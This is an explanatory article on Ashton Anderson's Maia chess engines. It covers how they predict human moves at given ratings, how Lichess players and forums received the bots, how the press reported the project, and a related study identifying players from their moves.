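# How the press and chess players received Ashton Anderson's Maia chess engines

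## What Maia is and how Anderson introduced it in 2020

Maia is a family of chess programs that predict the move a human player of a given strength would make, whereas most chess programs look for the best move. Ashton Anderson, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, leads the project. According to Microsoft Research's *Project Maia*, it grew out of a conversation between Anderson and Siddhartha Sen, a Microsoft researcher and fellow chess enthusiast. They wondered whether chess computers could do something more useful for people than regularly beat them. Reid McIlroy-Young, then a doctoral student in Toronto, and Jon Kleinberg, a computer scientist at Cornell, worked with them on the first version, Maia-1, which came out in 2020. Maia-2 followed in 2024 and Maia-3 in 2026.

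The four described Maia-1 in a research paper, McIlroy-Young, Kleinberg and colleagues' *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020), and explained it to general readers in three posts. CSSLab, Anderson's research group, published the first on 24 August 2020, in the week of the conference where the paper appeared. Microsoft Research's *The human side of AI for chess* (2020) followed on 30 November. The third, Anderson, McIlroy-Young and colleagues' *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine*, was a guest post on the chess site Lichess. It is undated, but it appears in the site's blog between two of Lichess's own posts, *Return of the GMs*, about the first tournament of the new year for titled players, and *Daniel Naroditsky wins the first Bullet TA of the year* (2021). That places it in early 2021, most likely January.

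### Engines, ratings and Lichess

A chess engine is a program that analyses positions and chooses moves. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. The University of Toronto's *To err is not just human* pointed out in 2021 that a desktop computer can now run stronger engines than Deep Blue. Maia is compared with two modern engines, Stockfish and Leela. Stockfish searches a huge tree of possible continuations and scores the positions they lead to in hundredths of a pawn. Leela, an open-source program modelled on DeepMind's AlphaZero, also searches ahead, but it judges positions with a neural network that learned chess by playing against itself. Many commentators thought AlphaZero played more like a human than older engines did.

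Lichess is a free, open-source site where people play chess online. By 2020 its users had played more than a billion games, and the site publishes the records. Each player has a rating that estimates their strength from their results. It rises after a win and falls after a loss, and it changes more when the result is unexpected. According to McIlroy-Young and colleagues, the average rating on Lichess was 1525, with 5% of players below 1000 and 10% above 2000. The team's posts use the term "Elo" for Maia's levels, after the older system from which the Lichess one descends, but the levels are Lichess ratings, which are on a different scale from over-the-board tournament ratings.

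Ordinary players get surprisingly little out of strong chess engines. CSSLab wrote that playing one at full power means getting "crushed like a bug every single game". The engine's advice is also flawed, because it suggests moves that the engine itself would follow up correctly. A novice who copies an advanced move may not understand the resulting position, so Microsoft Research called such suggestions potentially dangerous.

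The usual remedy is to weaken the engine by limiting how many moves ahead it can look. Lichess offered eight levels of Stockfish weakened this way. To see whether this resembles human play, McIlroy-Young and colleagues tested 15 versions of Stockfish, each with a different limit, on positions from real games. The versions picked the human's move between 33% and 41% of the time. Every version predicted players rated 1900 better than players rated 1100, and the strongest versions best predicted players at almost every level, including weak ones. So a weakened Stockfish may lose about as often as a weak human, but in a different way. CSSLab compared its play to "regular Stockfish chess with a lot of noise mixed in".

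Early, partly trained versions of Leela were no better at imitating weaker players. Each version matched human moves at about the same rate regardless of the players' ratings.

### How Maia-1 works

Anderson's team kept the general design of Leela's network but changed what it learns. They took Lichess games from before December 2019 in which both players fell in the same rating band, using nine bands from 1100–1199 to 1900–1999. They left out the fastest games, with a minute or less per player, and any moves from the point where a player had under 30 seconds left, since people that short of time care more about the clock than the board. They then trained a separate network for each band on 12 million games.

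The network receives a position and the twelve moves that led up to it, six by each player. It outputs a probability for each possible move and an estimate of the player's chance of winning. During training, the software adjusts the network to give a higher probability to the move the human actually made, whether or not that move was good. AlphaZero's network has the same kind of output but learns to favour the move most likely to win.

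Maia plays the move to which it assigns the highest probability, without searching ahead. This is the oddest part of its design, because engines get much of their strength from search. McIlroy-Young and colleagues tried adding a little search and found that accuracy dropped by 5 to 10 percentage points. Including the record of recent moves, by contrast, raised accuracy by about 3 points. They did not establish why search lowers accuracy. In a thread about Maia started by SoDesuNe (2021), users of a forum for the board game Go sensibly guessed that computers search in a way people don't, so search adds superhuman calculation to a network that has learned fallible human intuition.

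Each Maia is a file of network weights that users load into Leela's software. According to the project's code repository, *maia chess*, users should turn off search by setting a limit of one position. The team also put three of the nine models on Lichess as the bots maia1, maia5 and maia9, which were trained on games by players rated about 1100, 1500 and 1900. The bots play somewhat above those levels because a program that always picks the most common move avoids many of the mistakes particular to individual players.

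### What the launch figures measured

The team needed a number for "human-like" and settled on move-matching accuracy: the share of positions from real games in which a program's first choice is the move the human played. For each rating band they drew 10,000 games from December 2019, which the networks had never seen, and ended up with about 500,000 positions. They dropped the first ten half-moves of every game so that memorised openings would not count. (Microsoft Research gave this as ten moves by each player, which looks like a slip.)

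In the guest post on Lichess, Anderson and colleagues reported that Maia predicted the human's move up to 53% of the time, against around 43% for versions of Leela and 38% for Stockfish. Later versions of Maia have passed 53%, but these were the figures chess players saw first. They slightly overstate Maia's lead, because 53% is the best score of the best Maia model, while the other two figures are not peaks. In the paper, the best version of Leela reached 46.0% and the best Stockfish 41.1%, which puts Maia's best score about seven points above Leela's. That is still a clear lead, and the lowest score of any Maia model on players rated 1100 to 1900 was 46%, level with the best score of either rival in that range.

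A score of 53% is better than it may look, because no program that outputs a single move could get close to 100%. Players with the same rating often choose different moves in the same position, and the same player may choose differently the second time.

The accuracy of each model also depends on whom it is predicting. McIlroy-Young and colleagues reported where five of the nine did best:

| Model learned from players rated about | Predicts best at about | Accuracy there |
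|---|---|---|
| 1100 | 1200 | 50.8% |
| 1300 | 1400 | 51.8% |
| 1500 | 1700 | 52.2% |
| 1700 | 1800 | 52.7% |
| 1900 | 1900 | 52.9% |

Each Maia model predicts moves most accurately for players close to the rating band it was trained on, usually one band higher, and its accuracy falls for players rated above or below that. Neither Stockfish nor Leela showed this pattern at any setting.

CSSLab concluded from the pattern that "1100-rated style" exists. If weak players had been playing the same good moves as stronger ones with more random errors, no model could have specialised in them, because random errors can't be predicted. Maia Chess's *Introducing Maia* (2020), the version of the August post on the project's own site, gives an example. White can push a pawn to b6, attacking the queen, or capture on a6 and open the queenside. The push is tempting but wrong, because Black's reply wipes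 out most of White's advantage. The models for 1100 to 1400 predict the push, which the player in the game chose, and the models for 1500 and above predict the capture.

This style makes up less of a player's chess than the phrase suggests, because most of what Maia-1 learned is common to all the levels it covers. The models for 1100 and 1900 choose the same move in 65% of positions. The 1900 model predicts 46% of the moves of 1100-rated players, compared with a little over 50% for the 1100 model.

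The claim about mistakes drew on the same measurements. CSSLab reported that even when a player makes a terrible blunder, such as leaving the queen where the opponent can take it for nothing, Maia predicts that exact move more than 25% of the time. It misses most such blunders, but a quarter is a lot for errors that look accidental. In the paper's tests, the Maia models nearly always predicted both good and bad moves more accurately than the Leela models did.

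In a separate experiment in the same paper, the team trained another network, distinct from Maia, to predict whether a player was about to blunder, but not which mistake the player would make. They defined a blunder as a move that lowers the player's winning chances by at least 10 percentage points. Given the position, the players' ratings and the clock, the network was right 71.7% of the time on a test where random guessing would score 50%. The best method they tried without a neural network scored 63.0% with the same information.

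### What the team wanted Maia for

Teaching comes up most in the posts. An engine can list every imperfect move in a game, but for an average player that list is long and has no order. CSSLab proposed that Maia could separate the predictable blunders in someone's games from the random ones. Predictable blunders are the ones that players of that level tend to make, so they are something to study. Comparing the nine models would show at what rating people stop making a given blunder. On Lichess, Anderson and colleagues said they planned to release test versions of learning tools, with analyses of users' games and personalised puzzles, and invited readers to sign up to an email list for news.

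Anderson and his colleagues described the benefits more carefully, writing that such guidance "could be valuable". That caution was right, because the experiments in the 2020 paper measured how well networks predict moves and blunders, and none of them involved anyone learning chess. It seems plausible that a program that can predict typical mistakes would make a better teacher, but somebody would have to build the teacher and test it on students.

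The team also wanted Maia to be a good opponent. CSSLab noted that people had been trying to make human-like engines for decades, partly because "they would make great sparring partners". The evidence for this was also indirect, because move-matching accuracy treats each position by itself, and a program could match half of a player's moves and still feel strange over a whole game. The Lichess post mentioned plans for Turing tests, in which players would try to tell Maia from a person, and these would have been a more direct test.

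Another plan was to imitate individual players, using models that continue training on one person's games. Microsoft Research described these models in a post but rewrote that part in July 2021, and the figures seem to have changed. In January 2021 SoDesuNe, linking to the post, put the models' accuracy at about 75%. The figure in the revised text is "up to 65%".

The research aim behind Maia had little to do with chess. McIlroy-Young and colleagues treated the game as a model system, a simple case that stands in for harder ones, as fruit flies do in genetics. They chose chess because machines already play far better than people, online games record every human decision with its exact context, and the players range from beginners to world champions. They had in mind fields such as medicine, law, hiring and lending, where people may go on making decisions alongside capable software and would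 benefit from software that models how they decide. They left the step from chess to those fields for future work.

### What "aligning" means in the paper's title

*Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* uses "aligning" to mean making a system act as people do, decision by decision. In discussions of AI safety, the word usually means getting a system to pursue what people want. McIlroy-Young and colleagues did not consider equal results enough, because a person and a program can be right equally often and still make mistakes in different cases.

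The two meanings of alignment differ when a player blunders. A player who leaves the queen hanging still wants to win. A program that predicted the blunder exactly would be well aligned in the paper's sense, but a program designed to serve the player's goal would have suggested another move. Stockfish is excellent at finding winning moves and poor at matching human ones. The teaching plans connect the two meanings, because a tool that predicts a mistake can help the player avoid it, but Maia-1 only made the predictions. The team came closest to the safety researchers' meaning on the project page, where Microsoft Research wrote of AI that is "compatible with humans and synergistic with their goals".

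General readers saw little mention of alignment. CSSLab used the term only when citing the paper's title, and Anderson and colleagues left it out of the Lichess post. Microsoft Research used it in its own prose, calling the attempt to make the same fine-grained decisions as humans "a good starting point for aligning AI with human behavior in chess". The Toronto group kept the term in its academic work. The 2024 paper behind CSSLab's *Maia-2*, which also predicts human moves, has "Human-AI Alignment" in its title.

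## How Lichess users and other players took to the first bots

The bots maia1, maia5 and maia9 joined Lichess on 24 February 2020, six months before CSSLab's first post about Maia. The longest discussion of them is the comment thread that opened in early 2021 under Anderson and colleagues' guest post. Shorter threads appeared on the rival site Chess.com and on TalkChess, a forum for engine developers and testers. Forum commenters are self-selected, and few of them gave their own rating, so the threads show what some players noticed but not how common any opinion was.

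Playing time is a better sign of the bots' popularity. By June 2024, Lichess had recorded 8,324 days of play by maia1, or nearly 23 years, which is possible because a bot can play many games at once. Maia9's total rose from about 3,981 days in June 2024 to 6,305 in April 2026, so it was playing an average of three or four games at any moment in that period, though some of its opponents may have been other bots.

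### What players liked

Most of the praise compared Maia with other programs that play below full strength. One commenter under the guest post preferred the Maia bots to Chess.com's because their play felt more human. In the Chess.com thread *Maia Chess*, PsychoPanda13, a self-described beginner, wrote that Chess.com's bots would follow opening theory for a while and then play a move "which makes no sense whatsoever".

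Another member of that thread, gargraves, beat the 1500 model four games to one and enjoyed punishing its repeated mistake of putting the queen's knight in front of the pawn that Black normally uses to challenge White's centre. It was a pleasure gargraves had not had against any other weakened program. In the middlegame and endgame, though, gargraves found it hard to say how Maia differed from other bots.

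In a blog post titled *Maia9 BOT First Impression*, a Lichess user found maia9 more human-like than the site's weakened Stockfish. The blogger had just beaten maia9 after it blundered badly on move 23. It had won plenty of their other games, but the blogger wrote that the occasional victory "keeps me coming back". In a February 2024 update, the blogger reported losing again.

A commenter under the guest post called Maia "the most exciting thing to happen to computer chess since they overtook humans" and was struck that a realistic weak opponent had taken so much longer to build than an unbeatable one. Another user insisted that the bots' mistakes "have been already coded", which was wrong, since the networks had learned them from human games.

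### Too strong and too weak

Players repeatedly complained about the bots' strength. A user called saxndi, who was about as strong as maia1, wrote that it made silly blunders "but then it attacks like a GM [grandmaster] in some positions". Saxndi had no chance against maia5. A player who gave their rating as 2300 estimated that the Maia they had faced was around 2000. On Chess.com, jarekczek wanted an opponent weaker than Stockfish's 1350 setting and ran eight 50-game matches between that setting and the 1100 model. Maia averaged 54%, with results from 41% to 66%, so it was slightly stronger than the Stockfish setting.

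Other players found the bots easy to beat. A Chess.com member rated well below 1900 beat maia9 easily. Branislav Đošić wrote in the TalkChess thread *The most human-like engine?* (2022) that he had won a single fast game against the 1900 model "rather easily", and he wished for a 2100 version. Odd Gunnar Malin, who gave his rating as over 1700, had no trouble with it either. He guessed that 1900 on Lichess meant little more than 1500 in over-the-board chess, and the difference between rating scales probably explains some of these reports.

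The bots' own Lichess ratings explain more of them. In *Humanlike Bots (Maia, Lc0, Hiarcs, etc.)* (2025), a thread on the forum of the electronic chessboard maker ChessUp, a company representative listed their ratings in rapid chess, the slower of the site's two most popular speeds, on 23 August 2025:

| Bot | Learned from players rated about | Own rating | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| maia1 | 1100 | 1495 | +395 |
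| maia5 | 1500 | 1622 | +122 |
| maia9 | 1900 | 1688 | −212 |

The bots had similar ratings at other times. In mid-2024 maia1 was rated 1502 and maia5 1665, and maia9's rating in the faster blitz games was 1644 in June 2024 and 1686 in April 2026. Both groups of complainers were therefore right, because the weakest bot is far too strong for its label and the strongest is too weak. Maia1 and maia9 learned from groups of players 800 points apart, a gap at which the stronger side should win almost every game. The bots themselves are fewer than 200 points apart, so by the usual rating formula maia9 should score about 75% against maia1.

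ChessUp's representative concluded that "Maia gets the human like play right, but the strength wrong". The company had an interest in criticizing Maia's strength, since it sells boards with its own beginner engine and was explaining why it had not used Maia. But the ratings support the criticism.

### The committee explanation

Anderson and colleagues had already answered the first complaint in the guest post. They wrote that Maia aims to play the average move of players at its level, which makes the 1100 model "more like playing a committee of 1100-rated players" than like playing one of them. Several commenters had started playing without reading that far. When saxndi complained, b4ux1t3 passed on the explanation and admitted making the same mistake.

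To see how the averaging effect works, suppose a player faces 40 positions in a game and has a 10% chance of blundering in each, which makes four blunders on average. Suppose also that in all 40 positions, the move that players of this level choose most often is sound. A program that always plays the most common move then makes no blunders, although it learned from people who average four a game.

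The benefit depends on players blundering in different positions. Suppose five of the 40 positions instead contained a trap, and 60% of players fell into each one by choosing the same bad move. If the other 35 positions were easy enough that players still averaged four blunders, the program would fall into all five traps and do worse than a typical player. Averaging therefore removes scattered errors but keeps shared ones, which fits the guest post's remark that Maia "still makes a lot of human-like blunders".

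On the Go forum where SoDesuNe started a thread about Maia, Bill Spight recalled that something similar had happened in Go, where the program Crazy Stone learned from amateurs of a given level and played a couple of handicap stones better than they did. He suggested that the wisdom of crowds was the reason.

Averaging explains why maia1 plays above 1100, but not why maia9 is rated about 200 points below the players it learned from. The guest post's claim that each Maia plays above its training range is wrong for maia9, judging by ratings since 2024.

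The lack of search is a likely cause. Dietrich Kappe, who trains small chess networks himself, warned in the 2022 TalkChess thread that without search the Maia models are "very susceptible to tactical oversights". A human rated 1900 looks a few moves ahead before playing a natural-looking move, and maia9 does not. A network can play well without search if it learned from strong enough games. According to the blog post *Engine sparring*, the grandmaster Matthew Sadler estimates that Leela without search plays at over 2100 on the international over-the-board scale. Leela's network learned from superhuman play, whereas Maia's learned from the moves of club players but doesn't do the calculation that normally supports them. ChessUp's representative named a smaller cause, which is that anyone can challenge the bots, so they play many people far from their own rating.

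A commenter under the guest post had hoped that computer analysis would one day label a mistake "typical of below-1500", and CSSLab had proposed something similar. In *Testing Maia's Puzzle Performance*, the Lichess blogger jk_182 set out to build this by showing each position to all the models and grading the error by the strongest model that made it. But in most positions the models agreed, and sometimes a lower-rated model played the right move when a higher-rated one did not.

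To find out why, jk_182 gave three of the models 20,552 tactical puzzles from Lichess, each of which people had attempted at least 20,000 times, and calculated the rating that matched each model's results. When only complete solutions counted, the 1100 model performed at 1336, the 1500 model at 1362 and the 1900 model at 1363. Puzzle ratings use their own scale, so the differences between the models matter more than the ratings themselves, and the largest difference was only 27 points. A 1900 player is better at tactics than an 1100 player largely because of calculation, and the networks seem not to have learned much of that from the moves alone. jk_182 gave up on using Maia to grade mistakes. Puzzles are a harsh test because they require one exact and often surprising move, but the results are still a poor sign for the teaching tool that CSSLab had in mind.

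Users kept asking for bots outside the 1100 to 1900 range. One wanted a Maia at around 800, and others asked for 2200 or 2300. Another commenter pointed out that Lichess has far more games in that range to learn from. *Engine sparring* judged maia9 too weak for anyone above 2000 on Lichess. When a player in the Lichess thread *Training with Chess Bots on Lichess* wanted a human-like opponent above 2300, the author of another bot suggested Boosted_Maia_1900 or Boosted_Maia_1700.

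### Endgames, openings and exchanges

Players disagreed about Maia's endgames. One commenter under the guest post felt lucky to have drawn against the bot. The commenter thought it might pass for human in the middlegame "but not at all at the endgame", and noticed that it repeated positions the way engines do. On Chess.com, NikkiLikeChikki found its endgames too precise. In *Looking for a bot to practice endgames*, a Lichess user found maia9 too weak for the purpose.

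A player who wanted to practise winning won positions praised Maia in a thread on the discussion site Lemmy, *Is it Possible to Meaningfully Practice Winning Endgames Against Computers?*. Stockfish is a bad partner for this because, when every move loses, it doesn't favour the one a person would find hardest to meet. It may move its king away from the action just to delay mate. Maia plays what a human defender would play, and the player reported that maia9 "keeps whacking me" in positions where Stockfish was easy to beat.

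The evidence favours those who found the endgames weak. In jk_182's test, the Maia models did worse on endgame puzzles than on earlier stages of the game, which the blogger attributed to the training games containing fewer endgames. Before training his own networks, Kappe had the final positions of Lichess games played out to the end, because otherwise the networks "don't know how to play endgames or up a queen". People tend to resign when they are a queen down, so their games rarely show how the winner would have finished. None of this means Maia defends badly, so the player on Lemmy may well have been right too.

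The team responded most clearly to complaints about the openings. At first the bots played the same moves every time. A Lichess user who kept getting nearly identical games asked Anderson for an opening book, a stored list of opening moves, so that the bot could pick at random from the three most popular. The team agreed that it needed "to inject a bit of randomness". In December 2020 somebody brought a similar complaint from Twitter to a TalkChess thread that asked whether Maia chess was "the holy grail for computer chess". A member announced in the same thread that the bots now had an opening book of moves that players at their level use.

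That did not satisfy NikkiLikeChikki, who complained that the bots knew "WAY too much theory" and always followed the main lines of the Leningrad Dutch, an opening that few weak players have studied. The suggested remedy was to use the most common replies at each rating, but that could produce the same problem, because a sequence of moves can be rare at a given rating even when each move is common. If 70% of players chose the main move at each of the first ten moves of a main line, only about 3% would play all ten, but a program that always chose the most common move would play them every time.

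A similar effect may explain another complaint, that maia1 and maia5 exchanged pieces too often. A capture is often the one obvious move in a position, while players who prefer a quieter move are split among several. A program that always picks the most popular move would then capture more often than the people it learned from. This is a guess, and nobody in the thread counted the exchanges.

### Speed and the clock

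The first bots moved instantly, which made them seem less human and gave them an unfair advantage on the clock. One player who was "impressed in how human the moves are" had lost on time to maia9 after having 25 seconds left to the bot's one. Anderson's team adjusted the move times, and a user thanked him for the change, which "already make it feel much better", although another user in the same discussion found that Maia moved "way too fast". The bots later accepted commands in the chat window. According to the Lichess thread *go and fast do not work anymore in maia bot games*, typing "go" or "fast" made maia9 move instantly, and "slow" made it move more slowly. The user who started the thread was annoyed that the commands had stopped working and the bot was now too slow.

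Delaying a bot's moves makes it seem to be thinking but doesn't change which moves it plays. One commenter wondered whether Maia took the time limit into account, since an 1100-rated player is much worse with five minutes than with an hour. Another mistakenly said that Maia took the remaining time into account, when only the team's separate network for predicting blunders did.

Maia plays equally well however little time it has, while its human opponents play worse when short of time. That fits the report of a user who played three games against maia9 with 15 minutes each and 15 seconds added per move. The user thought the bot made too many mistakes for such slow chess and seemed "tuned for blitz". Another player gave maia1 ten out of ten after it lost a rook, stopped moving and lost on time.

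### Cheating and cloned engines

Many readers quickly saw that a program that plays like a person might help people cheat. One user asked McIlroy-Young whether it would be harder to catch cheaters who used Maia. Another shared the worry but was sure that the site would "have some type of way to figure it out". On TalkChess, Alayan Feh called the project very impressive and predicted that "near undetectable online cheating comes next". Someone in SoDesuNe's thread on the Go forum supposed that people must already have started cheating this way.

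The worry about cheating is reasonable, since one way to catch a cheat is to compare a player's moves with a strong engine's, and Maia's moves would not stand out. But someone who copied maia9 would play only like a 1700 on Lichess, which would help a beginner a great deal but be no use to a strong player.

Engine builders on TalkChess worried that models like Maia could make copied engines harder to identify. In *Maia Chess, Engine Similarity, and Detecting Clones*, Birchfield cited the team's early figure of 75% accuracy for models of individual players. He suggested that a similar model trained on Stockfish's games might choose Stockfish's moves often enough to look like a copy without containing any of its code. A dishonest seller who had copied Stockfish could then claim to have trained such a model. Feh doubted that the method could approximate a strong engine, and another member, carldaman,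 said that a few blunders among the other 25% of moves would ruin the imitation.

### Video makers and coaches

The first video about Maia to reach a large audience was probably a 35-minute introduction by Jerry of the YouTube channel ChessNetwork, published on 1 December 2020, the day after Microsoft Research's post. Two weeks later it had more than 35,000 views and 360 comments, according to the blog post *Maia, not Maya* (2020). Antonio Radić, who presents chess on YouTube as Agadmator, also played a Maia bot on camera. A viewer, PsychoPanda13, reported on Chess.com that Radić rated it far above 1100, which agrees with the bot's rating. In *Chessnut EVO (Prototype)*, the amateur video maker vitualis tried the Maia built into an electronic board. It went for a well-known attack and ran into a prepared counter-gambit, and vitualis was delighted that it "does get trapped in a human-like way".

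Named coaches said little on record about the bots, which is disappointing given how much the Maia researchers talked about teaching. The closest is advice from a Lichess user who works with students, in the thread *Can I play someone and also have a button to call up*. The user had trouble finding opponents of the right level who don't "blow up and quit or rage like humans sometimes do", and recommended an unrated game against maia1 or maia9. The user advised the teacher to sit beside the student and watch without interfering, since the student's decisions will show what to work on next. Maia serves only as a patient opponent here, and the teacher still has to identify the student's weaknesses.

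In June 2024, Steve Maughan, who writes chess engines, suggested combining Maia with a search to systematically find opening lines that are unsound but very hard for players below 2000 to meet. People who write opening courses often describe lines this way. The search would choose positions where the best reply is hard to find at a given rating and the most likely replies lose. Maughan posted the idea in a TalkChess thread started by Picado (2024), *The Maia Project = is a human like neural chess engine*, which another member had dismissed as "old news".

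## How the press reported Maia in 2021 and 2022

Most people outside chess who heard about Maia did so in early 2021, almost a year after the bots joined Lichess. *Research summary* (Criswell, 2020) had already described the paper for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute a month before the conference. The news reports came only after the University of Toronto and Cornell, where Kleinberg works, each put out an announcement.

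### What Anderson told reporters

The University of Toronto published two versions of its announcement, a general one and one from the computer science department titled *New chess AI bridges gap between human and artificial intelligence*. Both contain the same prepared quotations from Anderson. In the main one, he complains that existing engines list every move that falls short of "machine-like precision" but "can't separate out what you should work on". He said Maia could pick out the repeated mistakes typical of a player's level, and that "no other chess AI has that ability".

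Several outlets used another Anderson quotation, which is in neither Toronto version and probably came from Cornell's. In it, Anderson adds that there are mistakes people shouldn't work on yet "because they are still too difficult".

Suppose a player rated 1200 makes a dozen imperfect moves in a game. If the models for 1100 to 1300 predict three of them and the stronger models avoid those three, the player should study those first. If even the 1900 model makes two of the others, those two can wait. Moves that no model predicts are probably accidents.

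It's an appealing idea, and Anderson was right about the fault in existing engines. But the quotations present it as something Maia could already do, while the team's own posts had called it a possibility. Sorting mistakes this way requires the nine models' predictions to differ, and they mostly matched when the blogger jk_182 later tried a similar method. The university went further than Anderson, writing that chess computers had made "relatively lousy teachers – until now". At that point the public could use three Lichess bots and nine files of network weights, none of which offered any instruction.

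Anderson also described a personalised Maia, still in development, that would point out the errors it expected a particular player to repeat.

### Reports without interviews

Most outlets based their articles on the announcements. The Next Web's *This AI chess engine aims to help human players*, published on 27 January 2021, used one prepared quotation from Kleinberg and one from Anderson. SlashGear's *Researchers Built A New AI Chess Engine* paraphrased the same two remarks and did not name Anderson. Byteside's *New chess AI makes mistakes like a regular player*, published in February 2021, used two of Anderson's quotations and referred to Cornell's write-up.

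Even in Toronto, the local site blogTO's *Toronto scientists help create AI-powered bot that can play chess* mentioned Anderson as a co-author but quoted Cornell's Kleinberg, who compared chess to the fruit flies that geneticists study.

The reports share a statistic as well as quotations. The Next Web wrote that no human had beaten a machine in a chess tournament for 15 years, and SlashGear and blogTO wrote much the same. Byteside shortened this to "no one has defeated a chess computer in 15 years", which is wrong, because people beat weak chess programs every day and many had beaten Maia.

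The Next Web and Byteside correctly reported that Maia matched human moves about half the time, but they compared it only with Stockfish. Leela was the closer rival, so leaving it out made Maia's lead look larger than it was.

SlashGear credited the work to "Tisch University", which doesn't exist. The name presumably comes from a misreading of Kleinberg's title at Cornell, Tisch University Professor.

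Byteside's writer, who had not played chess for years, "somehow eked out a stalemate" against Maia's 1100 model. A stalemate is a draw in which the player to move has no legal move but is not in check, often because the winning side was careless. If Maia was winning, the game fits the evidence that it plays endgames poorly, though this is only one game.

### Wired's article and the question of credit

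Will Knight's article in Wired, *A New Artificial Intelligence Makes Mistakes—on Purpose* (2021), was the exception in early 2021. Knight interviewed Kleinberg and asked several outsiders for their opinions. The article was more about cooperation between people and machines than about chess lessons. Its subheading, as listed on Microsoft's *News & features* page, suggested that software trained on people's errors could cooperate and negotiate with them more successfully.

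Kleinberg told Knight to expect "a long transition period where AI and humans will be working together". As an example, Kleinberg suggested that software for training doctors to read medical images could predict their likely errors and help them correct these, according to Freethink's *Meet the chess AI you might actually beat*, which retold much of the interview.

The example is reasonable, but medicine lacks two things that made Maia possible. Maia learned from millions of recorded games, and no hospital has a comparable record of individual doctors' decisions. A strong chess engine can also identify nearly every bad move, while the right reading of a scan may stay in doubt for months.

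Matthew Sadler, the British grandmaster, called a training partner like Maia "a lovely idea" and saw "a huge need for club players to have engines that talk their language". He also imagined preparing for a world championship match against Magnus Carlsen with an engine that "plays just like Magnus". Maia already came close to what he wanted for club players, but imitating Carlsen was much harder because the team's personalised models needed so many games by one player. Microsoft Research reported that for players with at least 10,000 games, a personalised model was on average over 4 percentage points more accurate than the ordinary Maia for their rating. For players with fewer games, the ordinary Maia was frequently better. No world champion has played 10,000 serious tournament games, although some have played very many fast games online.

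Five years later, Sogliuzzo and Piette (2026) wrote in *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* that existing human-like models still fail to reproduce the behaviour of particular champions. They adapted Maia-2 to individual champions and added a small amount of search. They also objected to the usual measure, move-matching accuracy, because it counts a player's natural variation as error.

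The other two outsiders were more cautious. Julie Shah, an MIT professor who studies how people and robots work together, asked for validation. She was right to ask, because the team had tested Maia's predictions but not whether they helped anyone.

Matthias Söllner, a researcher at the University of Kassel, warned that people may distrust an AI that seems less effective. Such distrust matters more for an adviser than for an opponent. Chess players want an opponent who sometimes blunders, but a doctor would soon stop listening to an assistant that made the same errors as a junior colleague. A sensible design would use one model to predict the person's mistake and another to supply the right answer.

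Knight credited Kleinberg, apparently mistakenly, with leading the development of Maia and did not quote Anderson. Microsoft Research names Anderson as the project's lead investigator, and the project's site, Maia Chess' *Human-AI Collaboration for Chess*, lists Anderson as project lead and Kleinberg as a collaborator. Anderson is also the last author of the 2020 paper, a position computer scientists often reserve for the senior researcher in charge.

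Freethink and The Optimist Daily (2021) also credited Cornell without mentioning Toronto's involvement. Freethink wrote that "Joel Kleinberg", rather than Jon, led the work. It also wrote that DeepMind's AlphaGo won three of four games against the Go champion Lee Sedol, when it won four of five.

Another co-author, Siddhartha Sen, discussed Maia at length that July in the TWIML podcast episode *The Future of Human-Machine Interaction with Dan Bohus & Siddhartha Sen* (2021). Most of the 2021 coverage included only the prepared quotations from Anderson or left him out.

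### "Mistakes on purpose"

Other outlets went further than Wired's headline and described losing as the AI's aim. The Optimist Daily wrote that Maia's goal was not winning games "but rather learning how to lose them". BBC Science Focus' *AI has dominated chess for 25 years* later said that AI "now wants to lose".

Maia learned to predict human moves, good or bad, and it plays the most likely one. It plays the best move if most players at its level would, and it blunders only when a blunder is the most common choice. The network also estimates each side's winning chances, but Maia doesn't use that estimate to choose a move.

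Players who played against maia1, the weakest of the Maia bots, complained that it was too strong.

Wired's wording is defensible if it refers to the researchers' purpose. They could have filtered the bad moves out of the training games but kept them because they wanted a model of how people play. "Learning how to lose" can't be defended this way, because nobody on the team wanted that either. The phrase also hides what is useful about the program. Nobody learns anything from a program that loses on purpose, but they might learn from one that predicts where a person will go wrong.

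### Alignment and danger

None of these reports discussed AI alignment or safety in the sense of keeping capable systems under human control. Byteside used the word "aligning" only when it gave the title of the 2020 paper, where the word means matching human decisions.

SlashGear wrote that learning from AI systems is "difficult and potentially dangerous" because they approach problems so differently from people. This sounds more alarming than its source, the paper's introduction, where McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg wrote that algorithms may be "even dangerous for humans to follow". SlashGear did not explain that in chess the danger is only that a novice copies a move that is too advanced.

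It is understandable that journalists did not write about AI risk, since Anderson's prepared quotations were about learning and collaboration, and a program that plays like a club player is an unlikely subject for such a story. Privacy was the first serious worry they raised about the team's work.

### Identifying players from their moves

In January 2022 Science magazine published Matthew Hutson's *AI unmasks anonymous chess players, posing privacy risks* (2022). This time the reporter spoke to Anderson. The article covered behavioural stylometry, which is identifying people from patterns in their decisions, much as software can identify them from their voices or handwriting.

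Hutson reported that the researchers gave their system 100 games from each of about 3,000 known players, and then 100 new games from a mystery player. The system identified the player correctly 86% of the time, compared with 28% for another method.

The research paper, McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues' *Detecting Individual Decision-Making Style* (2021), used an approach borrowed from software that recognises people by their voices. The system turns each move a player makes in a game into a list of numbers, and a transformer, the kind of neural network behind modern language models, combines these into one list of 512 numbers for the whole game. Training on 63.7 million games by 16,181 people adjusted the network so that games by the same person got similar lists and games by different people got dissimilar ones. To identify an unknown player, the system averages the lists from the player's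 100 games and picks the known player whose average is closest.

For the main test, McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues removed the opening, because many people play the same memorised first moves in game after game. They also built a simple baseline that looked at only five of a player's moves in each game. Their results varied a great deal with the test:

| Games tested | Possible players | System | Five-move baseline |
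|---|---|---|---|
| Active Lichess players, from move 15 | 2,844 | 86% | 24% |
| Active Lichess players, whole games | 2,844 | 98% | 93% |
| Larger Lichess group, from move 15 | 41,184 | 54% | 8% |
| High-ranked players, from move 15 | 2,157 | 31% | 4% |

Hutson's 28% came from a variant of the baseline that used all the moves after the opening. The baseline was a deliberately simple method, not an earlier system. The system still beat it by a wide margin, and random guessing would have been right about once in 2,844 tries.

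The paper's abstract gives an accuracy of 98%, which confused some readers. A commenter under ChessBase's *Can Artificial Intelligence identify your playing style?* (2022), which reprinted the start of Hutson's story, pointed out that this didn't match the 86%. As the table shows, both figures are right, but the higher one includes the openings. It is also less impressive, because the baseline scores 93% from people's first five moves alone.

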